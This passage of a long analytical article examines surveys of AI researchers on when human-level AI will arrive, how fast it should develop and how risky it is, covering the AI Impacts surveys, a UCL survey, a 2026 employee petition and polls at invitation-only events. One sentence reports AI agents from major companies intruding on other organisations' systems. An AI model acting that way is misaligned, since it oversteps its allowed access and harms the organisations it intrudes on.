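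Articles that report these dates usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for at least one milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume science would continue "without major negative disruption", while those asked about full automation were not, so the second group may have been allowing for wars or other disasters. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance within 20 years was 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation. Even if a disruption would rule out automation completely, respondents would need to put the chance of one in those 20 years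 at roughly 65% to reduce the first figure to the second.

The forecasts for single jobs count against another possible explanation, that people think of physical work when they imagine automating an occupation but not when they imagine automating a task. Before the question on full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Grace and colleagues report a later 50%-chance date for AI researchers than for HLMI, although AI research involves little physical work and HLMI would include every part of it.

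The first survey had the same contradiction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. But the median estimate for automating AI research was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America.

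Respondents also named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56), and manual trades were not in the top five.

Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would replace their workers, which would add years to the forecast for any occupation. However, the aggregate date for truck drivers was only about 12 years away, even though replacing a country's trucks and changing its traffic laws would take a long time. If respondents were adding long delays for adoption, they weren't doing so consistently.

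The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. The full-automation group had just considered four jobs and then tried to think of one of the hardest jobs to automate, while the HLMI group received a single abstract definition. Thinking about a particular job probably reminds people of parts that are hard to automate, more than the phrase "every task" does. AI researchers know those parts of their own job best, which would explain why they gave it such a late date. Asking about HLMI after the same list of jobs would test this directly, by showing whether the gap shrinks.

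### Years and probabilities

The two answer formats allow a cleaner comparison because both ask about the same milestone. If you think HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, you can say so in either format. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues called the formats "logically equivalent", except that they sample different points on the curve, but found that respondents did not treat them that way.

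In 2023, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and within 34 years in the fixed-years group. The difference is just as clear in the raw answers, so the curve fitting didn't create it. The median respondent put the 10% chance at 5 years in the fixed-probabilities group and 10 years in the fixed-years group, and the 50% chance at 20 years and 40 years, respectively.

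Answers in the two formats were closer for full automation, at least at low probabilities. The median respondent expected a 10% chance of it within 40 years in the fixed-probabilities format and within 50 years in the fixed-years format.

The question format affected answers even about familiar occupations. For retail salespeople, the median answer in the fixed-years format was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier, according to Adamczewski, so the first group's median answer would have been unusually late in the second.

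The size of the effect has varied between surveys. In a regression on the 2016 survey that allowed for region, seniority and other traits, Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities format had a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the waiting time, which means it shortened the wait by about 29%. In the 2019 survey the coefficient was −0.57, which means the format shortened the wait by about 43%. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the paper on that survey, reports 57% because it misreads the logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. The paper also warns that none of its regression results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons.

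It isn't clear why the format matters. A respondent who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can enter low probabilities for every period in the fixed-years format, but in the other format must name a year for a 90% chance or type something like "never". Having to name a year could make the late dates earlier. This explanation is less convincing for the 10% dates, which also differ by a factor of two. No one knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the survey team weights them equally.

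### Confusion, different obstacles or no settled forecast

Some respondents were plainly confused. In 2023, 206 of the 2,752 people who answered the forecasting questions gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, even though the chance that something has become feasible by 2050 can't be lower than the chance that it has by 2040. Others seem to have thought that their three probabilities should add to 100%. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, along with incomplete and unreadable ones, which together made up about 8% of the total.

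The gaps in the published results come from the answers that remained, so these obvious errors can't explain them, but subtler misunderstandings could have gone undetected. The team found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100% to another question, which asked how much progress would have suffered with fewer resources. However, AI Impacts had tested the questions by asking trial respondents to think aloud as they answered, which should have caught the most common misreadings.

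Different obstacles could account for part of the gap between tasks and occupations. A researcher might picture software when thinking about tasks, and customers, colleagues and legal liability when thinking about jobs. The survey team suspected differences of this kind after testing the questions. But these differences can't explain the gap between the two answer formats, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI and faced the same obstacles.

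Many respondents may have had no settled forecast and worked one out when they saw the question. Their answers would then depend heavily on what the question brought to mind, which would help explain the format effect. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 8% said they had thought about it "a great deal".

In the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* gave its new respondents an easier milestone: machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined date was 2060. The same method gave 2058 for the harder AI Impacts definition used in 2016. This large change in meaning seems to have made almost no difference to the date, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" added decades.

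People's answers do change with the size of a milestone when a survey makes the contrast obvious, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did by asking about both 90% and 99% of paid tasks.

In 2019, the survey team also recontacted people from 2016 and gave them the original, harder definition. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant. If researchers in general had become more pessimistic by then, the easier definition might have cancelled out the change in the 2019 comparison.

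Individual forecasts could be unsettled even though the averages are stable. The even-chance date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and in 2023 it differed by only about three months between authors from the original two venues and those from the four new ones. But similar people who make up their minds on the spot, in response to the same words, will probably produce similar averages even if their individual answers are unstable.

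Unsettled forecasts are therefore the best explanation for the difference between formats, and probably for part of the difference between tasks and occupations. AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's limitations. Still, the answers aren't arbitrary. Changing the format doubles the typical wait for HLMI, but respondents who read exactly the same words also held very different views. Within the fixed-probabilities format alone, the late answer is seven times the early one.

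### From 2016 to 2023

The first survey went to authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied (21%). In 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 738 replied (17%). The table gives the aggregate forecasts from all three surveys, as Grace and colleagues report them.

| Milestone | Chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
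|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI | 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation | 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation | 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-chance date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the roughly 14 months before the next survey. The new venues can't explain the shift, because their authors closely agreed with the others. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. The team compared the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023, after trimming the most extreme ones, and found that the average predicted wait had fallen by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

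The shift was large even compared with the effect of the answer format. In 2023, the fixed-years group gave the later of the two formats' forecasts, a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years. This was still sooner than the 37 years forecast in 2022 with both formats combined.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the pattern of changes suggests that language models influenced the answers. In the trimmed comparison, the predicted wait fell by about 22 years for automating AI research, 6 years for a machine-written bestseller, and 5 years for good answers to questions with no definite answer. The predicted waits for truck driving, folding laundry and assembling LEGO didn't change detectably. The wait for publishable mathematical theorems didn't change noticeably either, which doesn't fit the pattern, though that estimate was very imprecise.

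Respondents revised their forecasts for narrower tasks much less than those for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Most of the tasks were only about a decade away, so their dates had less room to change, but HLMI's date also moved more in proportion, by about a third of the original wait. This suggests many respondents don't build their HLMI forecast from a list of tasks still to be solved. A general impression that AI is advancing quickly might shift a distant date much more than a near one.

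The 48-year change for full automation deserves less weight than the 13-year change for HLMI, because the 2022 date for full automation came from 202 respondents and was later than the dates from 2016 and 2023. Chance may therefore have exaggerated the fall. Between 2016 and 2023, the even-chance date for full automation moved 22 years earlier, while the 10% date moved one year later. The 10% date for HLMI also moved two years later. Respondents in the 2016 and 2023 surveys thus differed mainly on how likely these milestones were by the middle of the century or later, and much less on when the milestones would have a 10% chance of being reached. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024.

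### Asian and North American respondents in 2016

In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 30 years away among respondents whose first degree was from Asia and 74 years away among those whose first degree was from North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Grace and colleagues used the location of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin, and many in the Asian group were studying or working elsewhere by the time of the survey.

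The gap remained in the regression that controlled for gender, citations, seniority and answer format. North American respondents expected to wait nearly three times as long as Asian respondents, and European respondents about 1.7 times as long.

The gap depended on the milestone. The table gives the median estimates, in years from 2016, for when each job would be automatable.

| Milestone | Asia | Europe | North America |
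|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Full automation | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American respondents gave almost the same estimate for when truck driving would be automated, but North Americans expected retail sales to take twice as long to automate as Asian respondents did. Asian respondents' estimates put full automation about five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible. Only 97 people in the whole survey received the full-automation question, so the regional figures for it are very uncertain.

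Because the gap is so large, the combined date depends on who replies. The 2016 headline figure of 45 years lay between the two regional forecasts, and a sample with more Asian respondents would have produced an earlier date even if no one's forecast had changed.

The difference persisted in later surveys. For the 2019 survey, the regression in *Forecasting AI Progress* implied that Asian respondents expected a wait a little under 40% shorter than North Americans did. The 11-year gap in 2023 isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap in 2016, because the 2023 figure compares Asian respondents with everyone else, including Europeans, whose forecasts had been closer to the Asian group's in 2016.

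### Has progress sped up?

In all three surveys, most respondents thought progress in their field had sped up during their careers. In 2016, 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10% said it had been faster in the first half. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, and so was comparing roughly the last two and a half years with the two and a half before that. More recent advances are also easier to remember.

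The share of respondents reporting acceleration rose by only four percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. But opinion may have changed more than the question could show, because someone who had already noticed an acceleration in 2022 couldn't report in 2023 that it had become stronger.

The team made a third estimate of when AI might reach human level by extrapolating from respondents' experience. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, and assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. For example, if a field had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far below the 93-year forecast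 for full automation.

This is only weak evidence for the earlier date. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents' areas probably don't cover every task, so AI could reach human level in those areas before HLMI arrives. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods rather than tasks, and a few very successful methods might be enough for HLMI while the rest were still far from human level. The projection also doesn't account for acceleration, which would shorten the wait.

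Researchers disagreed much more about whether AI would dramatically accelerate progress. The team described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. AI Impacts reported that, of the 299 people who judged the argument in 2023, 9% thought it quite likely to be broadly correct, 20% likely, 24% about as likely as not, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely.

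A separate group estimated the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years, the same as in 2016.

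## How fast researchers want AI to develop

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a random group of respondents what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Respondents were told to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". The table gives the shares that AI Impacts published for the 675 answers, with the head counts they imply.

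| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 |

Altogether, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower progress. The gap is about 25 people, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The difference at the extremes is much less likely to be due to chance, because about three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". The Decoder also reported that difference, but it put the totals for faster and slower progress both at about 35%.

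The median answer was "current speed", but only about a quarter of respondents chose it. The other 73% wanted the pace to change, though most of them wanted only a modest change. Reporting just the median would therefore make researchers sound content with the pace of 2023.

Many people who worry about AI also think that if one company or country slowed down alone, it would hand the lead to a less careful rival. The instruction about "all projects" removes that worry, so the 34.7% favoured a worldwide slowdown, and some of them might have opposed a slowdown in only their own country or laboratory. The question was also about optimism, and a respondent could feel better about slower progress without wanting a law to bring it about.

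"Current speed" is also ambiguous. Most respondents thought progress in their own area had been accelerating, so keeping the current speed could mean holding AI progress at its 2023 rate or letting it continue to accelerate.

### Forecasts, risks and values

Different forecasts probably explain part of this split, though the shares alone can't show how much. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, and if it assigned the pace and HLMI questions independently, about 400 people should have answered both. Anyone with the data could check whether those who expected HLMI soon wanted AI progress to slow down.

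Other results from the same survey suggest that forecasts are only part of the explanation. Nearly all respondents gave probabilities for five kinds of long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet only 38% of those who answered the pace question wanted faster progress. If those who answered the pace question were typical, at least 30% of respondents were optimists who didn't want faster progress.

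Of these optimists, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Luye Bao and colleagues found a similar mixture in a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists. They classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 21% as simply positive.

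Two researchers can agree on every forecast and still want AI to develop at different speeds because they have different values. Suppose both put the chance that high-level machine intelligence causes human extinction at 5%, and both think that taking ten more years to build it would cut the chance to 4%. One thinks that almost any delay is worth a one-point reduction in the risk, because extinction would also rule out all future generations. The other opposes the delay because, during those ten years, people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

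Researchers may also disagree about whether slowing down would reduce the risk at all. This is a factual question about the effects of pace, and it has little to do with when HLMI will arrive.

Researchers who want slower AI progress may be worried about harms that could come before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information (for example, through deepfakes), 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. None of these harms depends on machines outperforming people at every task, so someone who thinks HLMI is a century away could still want slower progress because of them.

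Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about speed. Seventy percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 8% a lower one. Only 34.7% wanted slower progress, so at least half of those who favoured more safety research wanted the current speed or a faster one, again assuming the groups were comparable.

Respondents were more likely to call a risk important than urgent. The survey team described a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable.

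### Has opinion changed since 2023?

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This can't be treated as a rise from 34.7% unless the survey's authors, sample and exact wording are known.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes several incidents in the preceding months in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a more moderate pace of development, and the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. Researchers surveyed after these events could easily have been more worried than those surveyed in 2023.

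The share who want slower progress can grow without anyone changing their mind about the ideal speed. A researcher may have chosen "current speed" in 2023 because that year's rate seemed about right. If AI is now moving faster, the same researcher would have to answer "slower" to ask for the same rate. If a little under three fifths of the people who chose "current speed" did this, the share who want slower progress would grow from 35% to 50%.

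Wording can also have a large effect. Hendrix compared five national polls of American adults from 2026, each with a different question about the pace of AI. The share who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The polls differed in more than their wording, but they covered the same population in the same year, and their 22-point range is larger than the difference between 35% and a little over half.

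### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked a larger sample about a more extreme option. They took names from papers posted in four AI-related sections of arXiv, a repository where researchers share papers, often before journal publication. They emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Respondents came from at least 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

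About four in ten respondents disagreed with the statement that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Anyone happy with the current speed would probably have disagreed, so this doesn't mean that four in ten wanted a slowdown.

Only 9% of the UCL respondents thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. So at least roughly three in ten rejected developing AI as fast as possible even though they didn't think its risks outweighed its benefits. This fits the 2023 results, in which many optimists did not want AI progress to speed up.

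The UCL team also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. Those who agreed were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The question about whether AGI is inevitable gave no date, so a researcher could agree while thinking AGI is two hundred years away. This result therefore doesn't prove that people who expect faster progress also want it. The team also didn't define AGI, so respondents used their own definitions.

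Enthusiasm for AI might lead people both to expect AGI and to want it soon. Or people who think AGI will arrive whatever anyone does may see little point in delaying its benefits. Neither explanation covers everyone who thinks AGI is inevitable, because that belief seems to make some people more afraid. Among those who held it, 5% named existential risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want) as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the other respondents.

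Some researchers may care more about the field's goals than its speed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while the other 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

### Open questions and probabilities

The UCL team's best-known result comes from the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), compared with 3.4% for existential risk.

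The figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team grouped the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, which could make them about as common as malicious use. Some people in these categories may not have been thinking of catastrophe, so the share of respondents worried about catastrophe is probably between 3% and 12%.

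The speed of development accounted for only 1.6% of the main worries researchers named, and fears that progress might stall for 1.0%. Researchers will choose a preferred speed from a list, but few bring up the subject themselves. Some of the preferences recorded in 2023 may therefore have been as unsettled as many of the forecast dates for HLMI.

O'Donovan and colleagues think open questions give a truer picture of the field than forecasts do. They say that surveys asking for predictions, as most earlier ones did, "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that is normal in science. They object in particular to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which they say treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and, by asking for the probability of human extinction, left them no way to describe the risks in their own terms. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers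 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they say that researchers' answers are valuable for showing how researchers perceive risks today, not for predicting the future.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey question about extinction. It also reported a wider complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts from the harm AI already does in areas such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

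In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. That could reassure the public if it were true, and the only way to find out is to ask. Second, nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. AI Impacts concedes that the numbers are rough and says it would be better to respond with more careful analysis than to act on the exact figures.

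The complaint about hidden diversity is fair when someone quotes only a median, such as the 5% chance that the median respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome. It is less fair as a criticism of the survey, because AI Impacts published the individual answers and Grace and colleagues stressed how widely they varied. The objection to asking about extinction at all is harder to answer, because a researcher who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to discuss can only enter a low number, which looks the same as a careful estimate that the risk is low.

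Open questions can also hide some of what respondents believe. A researcher might see a 10% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because it is already happening. The UCL figure of 3% therefore doesn't show how many researchers think extinction is likely, and it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median of 5%. The two surveys had fairly similar results on everyday harms. False information was the most widely shared concern in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and disinformation was among the top three when the UCL team asked respondents to choose from a list of possible harms.

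AI Impacts also criticises the UCL survey's methods. It puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% figure includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure includes only the people in the final analysis. Counting everyone who finished gives about 5% for the UCL survey and 14% for the AI Impacts survey.

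Another of its criticisms was that the UCL team had not been open about how they chose their sample. This mostly no longer applies, since the 2026 paper describes the procedure. However, the team offered no payment, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. That could affect the answers about speed as much as those about risk.

### A petition by company employees

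Surveys of published authors include few of the people who build the most advanced systems. Some of those people made their views public in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July 2026 that listed 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as signatories. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

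The signatories say that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down if the need arises. The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, although Nolan's headline described their proposal as a "slowdown plan".

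It is therefore hard to tell from a signature how fast the signatory wants AI to develop. Someone who wants AI to move faster for the next two years could have signed in good conscience, and someone who wants it to stop immediately might have refused because the request was too weak. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the statement helps to establish common knowledge of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", and that he would like AI companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

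The statement also doesn't include the number of employees who saw it and chose not to sign, so the share who supported it is unknown. If 5,000 people saw it, the original 1,171 signatories would be 23% of them, and if 20,000 did, about 6%. Even the total number of staff at these companies wouldn't reveal the level of support, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never heard of it. Surveys have missing answers too, but people who reply can say that they want faster progress, an option that a petition doesn't offer.

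The number of names a campaign collects could be a misleading guide to what researchers want. In the 2023 survey, 675 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about pace. If they were typical of all respondents, about 960 respondents wanted slower progress and about 1,070 wanted faster progress, so campaigners on either side could have collected around a thousand names from the same group.

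The signatories also may not represent their colleagues' views. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

Unlike an anonymous survey, the petition shows who holds these views. The signatories include Amodei; Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, all of whom have some control over how fast their companies move. They argue that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The 2023 survey had respondents assume that a change of speed would affect every project equally, but the signatories say the world doesn't yet have the tools to make that happen.

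## Polls at invitation-only gatherings, 2025 and 2026

The employees who signed the statement on pacing belong to a small community of laboratory staff, safety researchers, funders and policy advisers. Many of them meet at invitation-only events, and some organisers poll their guests. These polls reach people whom surveys of published authors mostly miss, but the answers depend largely on who is invited.

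### The survey before the Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, runs the Summit on Existential Security for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed people who were about to attend, and 59 respondents agreed to have their answers published. The organisers acknowledged that the guest list already biased the sample and that leaving out everyone else biased it further.

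The survey defined AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted if machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers would use them. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour in almost the same words, but sets the threshold at all occupations.

| Chance of AGI | Answers | Earliest | Middle half | Median | Latest |
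|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48 | 2026 | 2028–2031 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 50% | 59 | 2027 | 2031–2036 | 2033 | 2045 |

Twenty-two percent of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, and 73% did so by the end of 2035.

These dates are far earlier than those the conference authors gave. In 2023, the median answer among AI Impacts respondents who named years was 20 years for an even chance of HLMI, or 2043. The most sceptical person in the summit survey gave a date only two years later.

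The easier definition must explain some of the gap. Among Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents in 2018, lowering the threshold from 99% of paid tasks to 90% halved the expected wait for specialised systems. But among 2023 authors who named years, the median expected wait for an even chance of full automation was 70 years, ten times the summit respondents' median for AGI. Automating the last 1% of occupations could add more years, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys. Even so, the difference in who was surveyed probably accounts for much of the gap.

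Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical work. One would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, and expected robots to be the limiting factor. Another pointed out that builders, barbers, restaurant staff and others whose work requires a human-like body hold more than a tenth of all jobs. An AI system could therefore outperform every office worker and still not meet this definition. Some of the disagreement within the group is probably about robotics.

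The middle half of people's median dates spans only five years, but each person may still be very unsure about the timing. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. His colleague Eli Lifland gave 2028 and 2165 for the same probabilities.

One reader of the summit results cited these two forecasts as evidence that the survey understated how much opinions vary. Another replied, correctly, that the forecasts show how uncertain each person is, whereas the survey shows how much people disagree with each other. The organisers didn't ask for a date beyond the 50% mark, so the later half of each person's forecast is unknown. A headline that these leaders expect AGI by 2036 could overstate their confidence.

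The respondents disagreed much more about danger. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of estimates ran from 14% to 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. Some of this spread comes from the word "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, though not necessarily a bad outcome.

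People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. With 59 people, a correlation this weak could also be due to chance.

### Dates and priorities

The survey's organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort towards each of several problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They didn't ask how fast AI should develop. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause listed as a separate category, and would have rated it "much more".

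The most popular choice for more effort was the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Takeover by misaligned AI had an average score of −0.14.

That second average combines two groups that disagreed. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less. The cutoff is right next to the median of 2033, so people whose forecasts differ by one year can be in opposite groups. The earlier group had at most 29 members.

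When people expect AGI could plausibly affect their priorities. Someone who expects it in four years may think there is barely time to learn how to control it, while someone who expects it in twelve may trust researchers to make progress on this and worry more about neglected problems. But a third belief could explain both answers. Someone impressed by how capable AI agents have become might expect AGI early and also find those agents frightening.

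The question was also ambiguous. As one reader noted, some respondents may have wanted to expand work on everything, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, where more work in one area means less in another. An average as small as −0.14 could easily come from mixing the two interpretations. The split between people who forecast earlier and later dates is harder to explain this way, because there's no obvious reason why the later group would imagine a fixed budget more often.

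### Objections to the guest list

The reader who pointed out this ambiguity also thought the exercise resembled an echo chamber. In his view, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos in which prominent members of the same circle promoted those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders in the field. He guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

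An organiser accepted that the event selected for a particular outlook, as a meeting about existential risk would. But he thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. The organisers highlighted certain memos at first, but soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the misuse of obedient AI received many votes, while some of the organisers' picks received fewer. He conceded that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos and agenda. He thought many others had probably answered first, though he didn't have the full data.

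The organisers could test this by comparing early replies with late ones. If the memos changed people's minds, support for work on human takeover should be higher among those who replied late. The criticism matters less for the AGI dates, since the memos in dispute were about which risks to prioritise.

A second critic was more concerned about the word "leaders". He listed several camps that care about existential risk, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause and people around Anthropic, and said that each has only a few real thought leaders. A poll of everyone at a large gathering averages those leaders' views with those of many less influential people. He suggested judging diversity instead by whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each camp, and guessed that the summit would get a medium score. An attendee estimated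 that about two and a half of the critic's five camps were decently represented.

The organiser said his main impression from the survey was that leaders hold a wide range of views. That fairly describes the answers about risk but fits the AGI dates less well, since they all fall within 18 years.

### Pins on boards at The Curve

The Curve is an annual conference in Berkeley that brings AI company staff together with safety activists, officials, union leaders and journalists. About 350 people attended in October 2025, according to *What I Saw Around The Curve*, by the writer Eli Pariser. A volunteer who helped run the event wrote in *Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025) that the careful selection of guests had made people from opposing camps comfortable enough to let their guard down.

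Attendees could answer several questions by placing pins on boards. One board showed a "technological Richter scale" for how much AI will matter. Level 8 is comparable to cars, electricity and the internet, level 9 to fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press, and level 10 to the rise of the human species. Most of the dozens of pins were at about level 10, with a handful at level 9, a few beyond 10 and one high in level 8.

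An attendee who wrote about the boards took the pin at 8 for somebody's opinion, but the person who had set up the board then explained that it was an example. The board had started with three pins, at 8, 9 and 10, to show people what to do. The ones at 8 and 9 didn't represent anyone's view. The person who set up the board had wrongly guessed that some guests would choose lower answers. Removing the two examples hardly changes the average, but it leaves every pin at level 9 or above.

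The pins may not have represented even the people at the conference. Sayash Kapoor, who helped originate the view that AI is a "normal technology", took part in a session there. He and his co-author compare AI to electricity and the internet, which would put it at about level 8. Either people with this view placed no pins or they chose a higher level than their arguments suggest.

The scale also measures how important respondents think AI will be, not how soon they expect its effects. Someone who thinks AI will matter as much as the rise of humanity could still expect the change to take a century.

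Another weakness was that, unlike in a private ballot, anyone placing a pin could see the earlier ones. The pins on a board about how events would unfold were clustered, which could mean that people agreed independently or that they copied the pins already there to avoid standing out. The boards also did poorly at revealing differences when the choices weren't mutually exclusive. When asked whether misalignment or misuse worried them more, almost everyone chose both.

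In conversations at the conference, Pariser found broad agreement that progress would keep accelerating, but a lot of debate about how quickly. People generally thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, was still some time away, which meant a few years to some and much longer to others.

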